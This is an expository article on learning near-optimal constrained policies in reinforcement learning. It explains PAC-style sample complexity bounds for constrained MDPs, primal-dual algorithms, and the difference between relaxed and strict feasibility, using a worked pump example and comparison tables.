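# Learning near-optimal constrained policies: what polynomial-time guarantees in reinforcement learning promise

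## What does it mean to learn a near-optimal constrained policy in polynomial time?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, works out how to act by trying actions and observing the rewards that follow. Often the learner must also respect a limit. A radio network should carry as much traffic as it can while keeping its average transmission power under a cap that limits interference and protects people nearby. A power grid has to hold its frequency within tolerance. *Learning with Safety Constraints* (HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues, 2020) uses both examples to motivate constrained reinforcement learning, where the learner maximises one quantity while a second stays within a limit.

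Theorists have proved that a learner can start without knowing how its environment responds and, with high probability, find a policy that earns nearly as much reward as the best policy satisfying the constraint. The number of trials it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Each phrase in this claim has a technical definition, and how useful the result is in practice depends on those definitions.

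### States, actions and value

The mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a finite set of $S$ states, a finite set of $A$ actions, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a transition probability $P(s'|s,a)$ that state $s'$ comes next. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on how the learner got there.

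For example, suppose a pump is either cool or hot. Its operator can run it fast, which earns 1 per time step, or slow, which earns nothing. Each fast step heats a cool pump with probability 0.5 and keeps a hot pump hot. After a slow step, the pump is always cool.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as "always fast" or "fast when cool, slow when hot", which we will call the cautious policy. The value of a policy is the total reward it earns on average. Over an endless run that total could be infinite, so theorists often count only the reward from the first $H$ steps, where $H$ is called the horizon. With $H=3$ and a cool start, always-fast has value 3. The cautious policy has value $1+0.5+0.75=2.25$, because the pump is cool with probability 1 at the first step, 0.5 at the second and 0.75 at the third.

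The alternative is to let the run go on for ever and multiply a reward that lies $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma=0.9$, always-fast is worth $1+0.9+0.81+\dots=10$ and the cautious policy about 6.90. Discounting amounts to a soft horizon. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, show that the first

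$$T=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\log\frac{R_{\max}}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}$$

steps carry all but $\varepsilon$ of the value, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. For the pump and $\varepsilon=0.1$ that makes 47 steps. This is why $1/(1-\gamma)$, here 10, takes the place of $H$ in discounted results.

### Probably, approximately, and polynomially

The learner does not know $P$ and has to estimate it from data, which can be misleading. If a cool pump is run fast ten times, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of staying cool every time, and a learner that saw only those results would estimate that running fast is harmless. A finite amount of data cannot rule out such luck or determine a probability exactly.

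The theorems therefore have two tolerances. The number $\varepsilon$ is the shortfall in value that the user will accept. The number $\delta$ is the probability that learning fails because of unlucky data, not the probability of an accident when the policy is used. An algorithm that meets both tolerances is called "probably approximately correct", or PAC, a term from supervised learning theory. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, a PAC learner for the pump returns a policy worth at least 9.9 in at least 95% of independent rounds of learning.

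"Polynomial" means that the number of samples must stay below some fixed polynomial in $S$, $A$, $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the horizon. That rules out trying the policies one by one. With 20 states and 4 actions, there are $4^{20}$ deterministic policies, more than a trillion, but only $20\times4\times20=1{,}600$ transition probabilities. A learner that has estimated these probabilities can use them to compute the value of any policy.

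A polynomial bound can still be enormous. For R-MAX, an algorithm described below, Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, give a bound that grows as $S^2A/(\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^6)$. For a two-state pump with $\varepsilon=0.1$, this comes to 8 billion steps, before constants and logarithmic factors. They caution that such worst-case bounds can be too conservative in practice, which is surely true of the pump, but a polynomial guarantee alone does not ensure a smaller number. $S$ also counts states rather than sensors, and thirty on-off sensors make about a billion states.

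Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes how much data the learner must collect from how much computation it needs to turn that data into a policy. For an ordinary MDP with known probabilities, only the computation remains, and it is fast. Value iteration works backwards from the last step, picking the best action in each state. With $S$ states and a fixed number of actions, it takes on the order of $S^2T$ operations to plan $T$ steps.

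A theorem that bounds only the number of samples leaves open whether the algorithm can run in a practical amount of time. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm*, by Kearns, Mansour and Ng, describes a planner for which the amount of simulated data it needs does not grow with the number of states, but its running time grows exponentially with the horizon. The paper shows that this exponential growth is unavoidable without further assumptions.

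### Where the guarantees came from

Before Kearns and Singh introduced the E3 (Explicit Explore or Exploit) algorithm, guarantees for learning in general MDPs were asymptotic. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, converges to the optimal values if it visits every state infinitely often, but this guarantee does not bound its error after any finite number of steps. Fiechter had proved a finite bound earlier, but it relied on a reset button that returned the learner to a starting state, which E3 does not need.

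E3 counts how often it has tried each action in each state. In a state with too little data, it takes the action it has tried least often there. A state becomes "known" once every action in it has enough trials for accurate estimates. The algorithm builds a partial model from the known states and merges all other states into one absorbing state with zero reward. It then computes the policy that collects the most reward in this model and the policy most likely to reach the absorbing state.

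One of the two is always worth running. If no policy in the partial model comes within $\alpha$ of the best $T$-step return in the real MDP, then the best real policy must get at least $\alpha$ of its return from paths that leave the known states. No path returns more than some maximum $G_{\max}$, so those paths have a combined probability of at least $\alpha/G_{\max}$. If $G_{\max}=10$ and $\alpha=0.5$, for example, some policy reaches an unknown state in at least one attempt in twenty. Each such visit adds data, and only $S$ states can become known, so exploration stops after polynomially many steps.

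Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, removed the explicit choice between exploring and exploiting. Their learner also keeps a model, in which every action with too few trials yields $R_{\max}$ and leads to a fictitious state that yields $R_{\max}$ forever. The learner follows the best policy for this model. If that policy keeps to familiar actions, the model is accurate there and the policy is near-optimal, since the real world cannot be much better than the optimistic model. If the policy tries an unfamiliar action, the learner gains data. Researchers call this "optimism in the face of uncertainty" and had used it as a practical trick for years before this proof.

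Kearns and Singh compared the learner's average reward with that of policies whose average settles within a given time, the mixing time. In the discounted case, their learner halts in some state with a policy that is good from there. Kakade instead counted the time steps at which the value of the learner's current behaviour is more than $\varepsilon$ below that of optimal behaviour from the same point, and called this number the "sample complexity of exploration". Strehl and colleagues call an algorithm PAC-MDP if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, this number stays below a polynomial in $S$, $A$, $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and $1/(1-\gamma)$, and "efficient" PAC-MDP if the computation per step is also polynomially bounded. As they point out, the definition limits how often the learner acts badly but not when or how badly, which matters most where a mistake cannot be undone.

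### Why optimism conflicts with safety

Optimism is efficient because it sends the learner towards whatever it has least data on. Suppose the pump learner has good estimates for everything except running fast while hot. R-MAX gives that action the highest possible value, $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)=10$, while slowing down has a value of 9 in the model. So the learner runs the hot pump fast. It would do the same if that cracked the casing, because its data doesn't distinguish a pump that would crack from one that wouldn't.

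The learner also needs more than one trial of an action before it counts the action as known. For two states, a maximum reward of 1, a mixing time of ten steps and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the threshold in Brafman and Tennenholtz's pseudocode is about 512 million trials. A practitioner would choose a far smaller threshold, but the learner must still repeat the untested action until it reaches that number. In *Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape (E^4)*, Bossens and Bishop (2021) write that the bias of a later optimistic algorithm "is likely to be unsafe".

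### Adding the constraint

A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, adds a cost $c(s,a)$ to every state and action and a limit $b$ on the expected total cost. Writing $V_r^\pi$ for the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ and $V_c^\pi$ for its expected total cost, both from the starting state, the problem is

$$\max_\pi V_r^\pi\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c^\pi\le b.$$

Some papers, such as *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022), reverse the inequality and treat $c$ as a second reward whose total must be at least $b$, which describes the same kind of problem.

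Let every step that the pump spends hot cost 1. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a cool start, the deterministic policies come out like this:

| Policy | Expected reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 10.00 | 8.18 |
| Cautious: fast when cool, slow when hot | 6.90 | 3.10 |
| Always slow | 0 | 0 |

If the limit is $b=4$, always-fast exceeds it, while the cautious policy stays within it but leaves 0.90 of the allowance unused. A third policy chooses between them at random at the start, running always-fast with probability 0.18 and the cautious policy otherwise. It uses the full allowance and earns about 7.44, which is more than any deterministic policy of this kind can earn within the limit.

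An example with one state and two actions shows why. The action "work" has reward 1 and cost 1, "rest" has reward 0 and cost 0, and the average cost per step can be at most 0.5. Always working incurs twice the allowed cost, and always resting earns no reward. A policy that works with probability $p$ at each step has average reward $p$ and average cost $p$, so the best choice is $p=0.5$, with an average reward of 0.5 per step.

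In an ordinary MDP, randomising never helps, because the value of a random choice is an average of the actions' values, which can't exceed the value of the best action. A constraint can rule out always taking the best action while still allowing a random mix that includes it. Vaswani and colleagues note that a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is enough in an MDP, whereas the optimal policy in a CMDP may need to be stochastic. A controller that tracks time could get the same long-run average without randomising, by alternating work and rest, but in the discounted setting the standard policies in these theorems don't track time.

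A common approach, the primal-dual method, subtracts a penalty $\lambda$, called the Lagrange multiplier, for each unit of cost and then solves an ordinary MDP with reward $r-\lambda c$. In the example, "work" is then worth $1-\lambda$, so the resulting policy always works when $\lambda$ is below 1 and always rests when it is above 1. No value of $\lambda$ makes the half-and-half policy the only optimal one. Vaswani and colleagues' algorithm therefore moves $\lambda$ up and down over many rounds and returns a mixture policy, which draws one of the rounds' policies at random and follows it.

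Whether a policy mixes once or at every step matters in practice. If a coin toss at the start of each run decides between always working and always resting, half of all runs cost 1 per step throughout, which is twice the limit. If the policy tosses the coin again at each step, the average cost stays close to 0.5 in any long run. Both methods satisfy the CMDP's constraint, because it limits only the average over runs.

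Under a constraint, "near-optimal" has two meanings, which differ in how they treat the limit. Let $V_r^*$ be the reward of the best policy that satisfies the constraint.

- Relaxed feasibility: $V_r^{\hat\pi}\ge V_r^*-\varepsilon$ and $V_c^{\hat\pi}\le b+\varepsilon$, where $\hat\pi$ is the policy that the algorithm returns.
- Strict feasibility: $V_r^{\hat\pi}\ge V_r^*-\varepsilon$ and $V_c^{\hat\pi}\le b$.

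For the pump with $b=4$ and $\varepsilon=0.6$, relaxed and strict feasibility both require a reward of at least 6.84. The cautious policy passes under both. Choosing always-fast with probability 0.25 earns 7.67 at a cost of 4.37, so it passes under relaxed feasibility but fails under strict. It earns more than $V_r^*$ because the benchmark must respect the exact limit, while relaxed feasibility lets the learner's policy exceed it slightly. Strict feasibility is harder to achieve, and how much harder depends on the Slater constant $\zeta$, the margin by which the safest policy's cost falls below the limit (4 for the pump, since always-slow has zero cost).

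Even a "strict" guarantee is qualified in two ways. The returned policy meets the limit with probability $1-\delta$ over the learning data, and the limit applies to an expectation, so individual episodes can exceed it.

### A simulator or the real pump

How the learner gets its data affects how difficult and how dangerous learning is. With a generative model, it can choose any state and action and receive a random next state, any number of times. Jamieson, in *Sample Complexity with a Generative Model*, calls this a simulator oracle and stresses that the queries are independent of one another. The learner can find out what happens when a hot pump runs fast without heating a pump. Kakade places this assumption between full knowledge of the environment and online access, where the learner has one unbroken stream of experience and sees only the transitions its own actions cause. Episodic learning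 is one intermediate case, in which the learner acts online but returns to a start state every $H$ steps.

A generative model suits a problem for which engineers already have a trustworthy simulator. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues argue that many applications do not fit because the learner may be able to reach a state only by following a policy that leads there, and because some states may be too unsafe to sample often.

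Online access brings back the conflict with optimism and makes it more severe. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, add a bonus to the estimated reward of each action and subtract one from its estimated cost. Both bonuses shrink as data accumulate, so an action with few trials is treated as more rewarding and safer than estimated.

HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues give a sound reason for being optimistic about cost. A model estimated from limited data may have no policy that meets the limit, even when the real environment has one. Their algorithm searches over every model consistent with the data, so that with high probability the true model is among them and the planning problem has a solution. This optimism means the learner may break the limit while collecting data, a period that a guarantee about the final policy does not cover.

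### The form of a typical theorem

For every CMDP in some class, and for every $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, the algorithm takes a number of samples polynomial in $S$, $A$, $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the horizon, and returns a policy $\hat\pi$ with

$$\Pr\left[V_r^{\hat\pi}\ge V_r^*-\varepsilon\ \text{ and }\ V_c^{\hat\pi}\le b+\varepsilon\right]\ge 1-\delta.$$

For strict feasibility the $\varepsilon$ after $b$ disappears, and the number of samples usually depends on $\zeta$ too. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues define sample complexity in this joint form, with the reward and all the constraints inside one probability. Bossens and Bishop's theorem for their algorithm E4 is a strict version that bounds computation as well as samples, and it has a further part about costs during learning. Behind the formula stand conditions, any of which can fail:

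- The environment is an MDP whose probabilities stay fixed, and the learner can see which state it is in. A pump with wearing bearings violates the first condition, and one without a thermometer violates the second.
- The states and actions are few enough for the learner to gather data on each of them separately.
- The learner has an upper bound on the reward and the cost of a single step.
- The cost function records the harm that people care about, and a limit on its expected total is the limit they want.
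- Some policy obeys the limit. For strict feasibility, some policy usually has to obey it with room to spare.
- The data come from an accurate simulator, or else from an environment where the learner can return to the states it needs to study. Bossens and Bishop assume a limited "diameter", meaning that from any state some policy reaches any other state within a bounded number of steps on average.
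- The planner can solve the estimated CMDP to the accuracy that the proof requires.
- Someone can afford the samples, since a polynomial may still run to billions.
- The data do not belong to the unlucky fraction $\delta$.
- The policy in use is the one the algorithm returned, coin tosses included, and it runs in the environment that produced the data.

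## How many samples does a constrained policy need?

For a tabular CMDP with a generative model, the number of samples needed is known up to constant and logarithmic factors. It depends mainly on whether the returned policy may violate the constraint slightly. Vaswani and colleagues obtain the bounds for both cases from one algorithm, using different settings for relaxed feasibility, which allows small violations, and strict feasibility, which allows none.

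### The algorithm, step by step

The learner does all its sampling at the start, and everything after that is computation. It queries the simulator $N$ times about each state-action pair, for $SAN$ queries in total, and estimates each transition probability as the observed frequency. If 47 of 100 queries about running a cool pump fast return a hot pump, the estimate is 0.47. These estimates form the empirical model.

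The learner then adds a small random number to each reward so that no two actions tie for best in any state. One step of the proof fails if there are ties, though they would not matter in practice.

Next, the learner changes the limit it applies inside its empirical model to $b'$. Vaswani and colleagues require a minimum rather than a maximum, so their signs are opposite to those below.

- For relaxed feasibility, $b'=b+\tfrac{3}{8}\varepsilon$, which is looser than the real limit.
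- For strict feasibility, $b'=b-\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\zeta/20$, which is tighter. (The theorem has 20 in the denominator and its proof has 40, but only the constant differs.)

The rest is the primal-dual loop. Starting from $\lambda_0=0$, the learner repeats two updates for $T$ rounds:

$$\hat\pi_t=\arg\max_\pi \hat V^{\pi}_{r-\lambda_t c},\qquad \lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta\left(\hat V_c^{\hat\pi_t}-b'\right).$$

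The hats mark values computed in the empirical model, and $\eta$ is a step size. The first update solves an ordinary MDP with the multiplier fixed at $\lambda_t$. The second raises the multiplier if the resulting policy exceeds the limit and lowers it if the policy is below it. After each round, the learner clips the multiplier to the range $[0,U]$ and rounds it to the nearest point on a fine grid. The learner outputs the mixture of the $T$ policies.

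In the pump example, suppose the model is exact, the limit stays at 4 and $\eta=0.01$. When $\lambda$ is zero, always-fast is the best policy. Its cost of 8.18 is 4.18 above the limit, so $\lambda$ rises by about 0.042 per round. After fifteen rounds $\lambda$ passes 0.61, where always-fast ($10-8.18\lambda$) and the cautious policy ($6.90-3.10\lambda$) have equal value, and the cautious policy becomes the better one. Its cost is 0.90 below the limit, so $\lambda$ falls by about 0.009 per round until always-fast is better again. From then on $\lambda$ stays near 0.61, with one round of always-fast for every four or five of the cautious policy. In the long run always-fast gets 18% of the rounds, the same share it has in the best policy for this limit. The first fifteen rounds all use always-fast and push its share above 18%, so the loop has to run long enough to make their effect small.

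The loop works because the problem is linear. Any policy determines how often, on average and after discounting, the system takes each action in each state. Reward and cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies, so the best constrained policy solves a linear program. In a linear program, replacing the limit with the right penalty per unit of cost leads to the same optimal value. This penalty also measures how much reward a slightly looser limit adds, which for the pump is 0.61 per extra unit of cost allowed.

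The proof requires many rounds, $T$. For $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=1$, ignoring constants, $T$ is about $10^8$ under relaxed feasibility. Under strict feasibility it grows as $1/((1-\gamma)^6\zeta^4\varepsilon^2)$, which is $10^8$ for $\zeta=10$ and $10^{12}$ for $\zeta=1$. At a millisecond per round, $10^8$ rounds take 28 hours and $10^{12}$ take 32 years. The sample bounds do not reflect this running time, because the rounds use no further samples.

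### Relaxed feasibility costs no more than an ordinary MDP

Vaswani and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the estimated cost of the returned policy differs from its true cost by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{C}{N(1-\gamma)^3}},$$

where $C$ grows only logarithmically with the size of the problem and with $1/\delta$. The same bound, doubled, holds for the reward. To bring such an error below a fixed fraction of $\varepsilon$, the learner needs $N$ on the order of $1/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$. It needs that many samples for each state and action, so the total is

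$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$$

up to constants and logarithms.

The limit $b'$ is looser than the real one by $\tfrac38\varepsilon$ because estimation error can make the best policy in the real environment look up to that much more costly than it is, and the policy must remain eligible. The returned policy can then exceed the real limit by up to $\tfrac38\varepsilon$ from the loosening, $\tfrac28\varepsilon$ from stopping the loop after finitely many rounds, and $\tfrac38\varepsilon$ from estimation error. These add up to $\varepsilon$, the most that relaxed feasibility allows.

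No algorithm can do better in general, because an ordinary MDP is a CMDP whose limit never matters, and earlier work had shown that ordinary MDPs need this many samples in the worst case. So if slight violations are acceptable, the constraint doesn't increase the order of growth in the number of samples.

This improved on the bound of HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, which grows with $S^2$. They could not say in advance which policy their planner would return, so they required the model to be accurate for all policies at once. The loop of Vaswani and colleagues mixes only policies that are optimal for some Lagrange multiplier on the grid. Each of these solves an ordinary MDP, and for such policies an existing proof technique gives a bound linear in $S$ if the best action in every state beats the second best by a small gap. The random numbers added to the rewards create that gap, and rounding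 the multiplier keeps the list of candidates finite. With 100 states, 10 actions, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=1$, the grid has about 600 million multipliers, but only the logarithm of that number, about 20, enters the bound. A standard CMDP solver might do just as well on the same data, but the best bound that Vaswani and colleagues give for one still grows with $S^2$.

### Why an exact limit costs more

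Under strict feasibility, a small error about the cost can cause a large loss of reward. Suppose the best policy uses the whole allowance, so that its true cost is $b$, and the data make it look $\varepsilon'$ too expensive. A learner that must not exceed the limit cannot return this policy as it stands. It can mix in the safest policy, whose cost is $b-\zeta$, with just enough weight $w$ to bring the apparent cost back to $b$:

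$$(1-w)(b+\varepsilon')+w(b-\zeta)=b,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w=\frac{\varepsilon'}{\varepsilon'+\zeta}\approx\frac{\varepsilon'}{\zeta}.$$

In the worst case the safest policy earns nothing while the best one earns $1/(1-\gamma)$, the largest possible total. The mixing then loses

$$\frac{\varepsilon'}{\zeta}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\gamma}=\frac{\varepsilon'}{(1-\gamma)\zeta}$$

in reward. For this loss to stay below $\varepsilon$, the learner must estimate the cost to within $\varepsilon'=\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\zeta$. Samples grow with the inverse square of the accuracy, so putting $\varepsilon'$ in place of $\varepsilon$ in the relaxed bound gives

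$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2\zeta^2}=\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}.$$

This is the strict bound of Vaswani and colleagues. In their proof, the loss is the change in the limit multiplied by the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which they show is at most roughly $2/((1-\gamma)\zeta)$.

Vaswani and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order for every algorithm that achieves strict feasibility, so a cleverer algorithm cannot avoid the extra factors. They construct $SA+1$ environments that are almost identical. In each, a fixed path leads from the start to each of a row of states, where an action either leaves the system in place, with some probability, or moves it on. One environment is the baseline, and each of the others changes that probability for a single state and action. That change determines which policies meet the limit and which of those is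 best, so the learner has to test every state-action pair to the fine accuracy $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\zeta$.

The lower bound applies to the worst case, when the discount factor is close to 1 and $\varepsilon$ is small enough. Many environments are easier. For the pump, $\zeta=4$ and $\gamma=0.9$, so in the worst-case argument a unit of cost is worth $1/((1-\gamma)\zeta)=2.5$ units of reward. The actual rate is 0.61. If this rate were known beforehand, the learner could tolerate an error about four times as large, and so would need only about a sixteenth of the samples.

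### The numbers for a hundred states

The table below assumes 100 states, 10 actions, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=1$. Totals therefore range from 0 to 100, and $\varepsilon$ is 1% of that range. The sample counts leave out constants and logarithms. The last two columns convert the counts into time, first for a simulator that returns a million samples per second and then for a physical process that returns one per second.

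| Guarantee | Error allowed in the cost | Samples | Fast simulator | One per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | about 1 | $10^9$ | 17 minutes | 32 years |
| Strict, $\zeta=10$ | about 0.1 | $10^{11}$ | 28 hours | 3,200 years |
| Strict, $\zeta=1$ | about 0.01 | $10^{13}$ | 116 days | 320,000 years |

The strict count is the relaxed count divided by $((1-\gamma)\zeta)^2$, where $(1-\gamma)\zeta$ is the safety margin as a share of the whole scale. A margin of ten per cent multiplies the samples by 100, and a margin of one per cent by 10,000. If the margin were the whole scale, strict feasibility would need no more samples than relaxed feasibility.

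The omitted constants are large. With $\delta=0.05$, the values in Vaswani and colleagues' proof raise the relaxed figure from $10^9$ to about $4\times10^{14}$ samples. A practitioner would use far fewer, but then the theorem would no longer cover the result. The table is more useful for its ratios than for its absolute numbers.

The strict bound goes to infinity as $\zeta$ approaches zero, and a margin of 0.1 already requires $10^{15}$ samples. At $\zeta=0$, even the safest policy only just meets the limit, so the learner has no safer policy to mix in, and no policy would meet a tighter limit. The method therefore can't compensate for the error that any finite sample leaves in the estimated cost.

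The relaxed bound does not contain $\zeta$ and holds even at $\zeta=0$. Loosening the limit gives the learner a margin proportional to $\varepsilon$, which serves the same purpose as $\zeta$ in the strict case.

This suggests a way to meet a limit exactly with fewer samples, if the user can give up some reward. The user can run the relaxed version with the limit set at $b-1$ and $\varepsilon=1$. The returned policy can exceed the lowered limit by at most 1, so it meets the original one. With $\zeta=10$, lowering the limit by 1 can reduce the best reward by up to a tenth, by the mixing argument above, so the total loss is at most 11 out of 100. The learner needs $10^9$ samples instead of $10^{11}$. With $\zeta=1$, this method guarantees nothing useful, because only policies as safe as the safest one meet the lowered limit.

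### Learning without a simulator

The early bounds were much larger. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues studied episodes of $H$ steps and gave their generative-model bound with its constants:

$$\frac{256}{\varepsilon^2}S^2AH^3\log\frac{12(N_c+2)SAH}{\delta},$$

where $N_c$ is the number of constraints. Their theorem covers only relaxed feasibility and only values of $\varepsilon$ below $\tfrac29\sqrt{H/S}$. With 100 states and 100 steps that means below 0.22, so the case $\varepsilon=1$ from the table lies outside it. At $\varepsilon=0.2$, with one constraint, 10 actions and $\delta=0.05$, the formula gives about $1.2\times10^{16}$ samples.

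The search over all plausible models is a linear program. Its variables are the probabilities that the system is in state $s$ at step $h$, takes action $a$ and lands in $s'$. Further inequalities keep the transition probabilities implied by these variables within the confidence intervals around the estimates. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps, the program has $S^2AH$ variables, or ten million for 100 states, 10 actions and 100 steps.

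Their online algorithm repeats this planning at the start of every episode and updates the counts during it. With high probability, its policy is near-optimal and within $\varepsilon$ of every limit in all but about $S^2AH^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. In simulations, the online learner did consistently better than the one with a generative model, although it used fewer samples. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues attribute this to the online learner collecting most of its data in the states that good policies visit, while uniform sampling samples states that hardly matter just as often.

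Liu and colleagues brought the loop of prices to the online setting. At the start of each episode, their learner runs the primal-dual updates in its current model and follows the resulting mixture for $H$ steps. It re-estimates a transition probability only when the number of visits to that state and action has doubled, and it then uses only the data gathered since the last update. This limits the number of data histories that the proof has to cover, and removes a factor of $S$. After $K$ episodes the algorithm returns a mixture of the policies from all of them. Liu and colleagues prove that

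$$K\approx\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{(relaxed)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad K\approx\frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}\ \text{(strict)}$$

episodes are enough, again up to logarithms. For strict feasibility the learner tightens the limit by $\zeta\varepsilon/(2H)$, which is the adjustment of Vaswani and colleagues with $H$ in place of $1/(1-\gamma)$. The guarantee is for the average over the $K$ policies, so cheap later episodes can make up for costly early ones.

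The relaxed result matches the known lower bound for ordinary episodic MDPs. For the strict result, Liu and colleagues apply the lower bound for generative models to online learning. A generative model can simulate the episodes of an online learner, so an online algorithm that beat the bound would also beat it when run on a generative model. They conclude that learning online is as easy as learning with a generative model.

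That conclusion is about rates of growth, and the papers use different units. Vaswani and colleagues count single transitions, while Liu and colleagues count episodes of $H$ transitions each. With $H=100$ and the other values as in the table, relaxed feasibility takes $10^9$ episodes, or $10^{11}$ steps. Strict feasibility with $\zeta=10$ takes $10^{11}$ episodes, or $10^{13}$ steps. The extra factor of $H$ is at least partly due to a harder problem. Liu and colleagues let the transition probabilities change between steps of an episode, so the learner has $H$ times as many to estimate, while HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues keep them fixed. As a result, the newer online bound of $SAH^3$ is smaller than $S^2AH^2$ only if there are more states than steps per episode, and with 100 of each the two are equal.

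### Several limits and long-run averages

Real systems rarely have only one limit. In the relaxed bound of HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, the number of constraints appears only inside a logarithm. Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos (2025), in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, extended the algorithm of Vaswani and colleagues to $d$ constraints by giving each its own price. Their bounds are

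$$\frac{d\,SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}\ \text{(relaxed)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{d^3SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}\ \text{(strict)}.$$

Ten constraints thus multiply the strict sample count by 1,000. One factor of $d$ comes from the grid, which has one dimension per constraint, so the number of grid points grows exponentially in $d$ and its logarithm grows in proportion to $d$. The strict proof adds a factor of $d^2$, which makes the bound cubic. Buckley and colleagues suspect that the cube is a weakness of their method, since an earlier strict algorithm by Bai and colleagues has a bound linear in $d$, although with a sixth power of $1/(1-\gamma)$ instead of a fifth. They have no lower bound for several constraints, so how much of the dependence on $d$ is unavoidable remains open.

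With several limits, $\zeta$ also becomes the largest margin that a single policy can keep on all of them at once, which can be much smaller than the margin on any one. Suppose the pump's operator wants to save electricity, subject to a heat cost of at most 4 and a throughput of at least 6. Always-slow has a margin of 4 on heat but fails the throughput limit. The cautious policy has the best joint margin, 0.90 on each limit. Adding the throughput limit therefore lowers $\zeta$ from 4 to 0.90 and increases the factor $1/\zeta^2$ about twentyfold, not counting the factor $d^3$.

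Many systems also run without end, and what counts is the average reward and cost per step. The discounted bounds look hopeless there, since they blow up as $\gamma$ approaches 1, but part of the growth comes from the units. A discounted total divided by $1/(1-\gamma)$ is an average per step. Write $\bar\varepsilon=(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$ and $\bar\zeta=(1-\gamma)\zeta$ for the tolerance and the margin in these units. The two bounds of Vaswani and colleagues become

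$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)\bar\varepsilon^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)\bar\varepsilon^2\bar\zeta^2}.$$

Enforcing the constraint strictly multiplies the number of samples by exactly $1/\bar\zeta^2$. The high powers of $1/(1-\gamma)$ are gone, but one factor remains, and it still grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. A theorem about true long-run averages must replace that factor with a measure of how long the system takes to settle, much as Kearns and Singh used the mixing time. If a system takes a million steps to settle, a learner cannot judge a policy's long-run average from a few thousand.

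### What the learner must know beforehand

All these algorithms are given the numbers of states and actions, the horizon or discount factor, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. They are also given the reward and cost of every state and action, mostly for convenience. According to Vaswani and colleagues, estimating rewards and costs is easier than estimating transitions and multiplies the number of samples needed by at most a logarithm of the number of constraints.

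Requiring the Slater constant $\zeta$ is a more serious problem. The strict algorithms use it to decide how far to tighten the limit and how many samples to take, so the user has to supply its value, which depends on the unknown environment.

| Result | Unit | Relaxed | Strict | Needs $\zeta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, simulator | samples | $S^2AH^3/\varepsilon^2$ | none | no |
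| HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, online | episodes | $S^2AH^2/\varepsilon^2$ | none | no |
| Vaswani and colleagues | samples | $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ | $SA/((1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ | if strict |
| Liu and colleagues | episodes | $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ | $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ | if strict |
| Buckley and colleagues, $d$ limits | samples | $dSA/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ | $d^3SA/((1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ | if strict |

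The learner can estimate $\zeta$ first. Vaswani and colleagues show that about $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\zeta^2)$ extra queries determine it to within a factor of 2. In the example with $\zeta=1$, that is $10^9$ queries, a small addition to $10^{13}$. For several constraints, Buckley and colleagues call $\zeta$ hard to estimate in practice and leave the problem to future work. The learner can use any positive lower bound instead, but a bound of half the true margin quadruples the samples. A guess that is too high is worse, because the learner then takes too few samples and the guarantee no longer applies.

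Some online methods also need a safe policy to start from. Liu and colleagues say their work assumes a known safe policy with a known cost, but their algorithm's inputs include $\zeta$ and no such policy. Knowing one would still help, because the difference between its cost and the limit is a lower bound on $\zeta$. Knowing a safe policy matters more when the learner has to stay within the limit from the first episode.

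### "Easily utilized in real systems"?

In the abstract of their 2020 paper, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues write that their result suggests the approach "may be easily utilized in real systems". Their reason is that, compared with the best bounds for ordinary MDPs, adding constraints increases the number of samples only by a factor logarithmic in the number of constraints. In their formula, with 100 states, 10 actions, 100 steps and $\delta=0.05$, going from one constraint to a thousand raises the sample count by about a third. This is a good argument that extra constraints require relatively few additional samples under relaxed feasibility.

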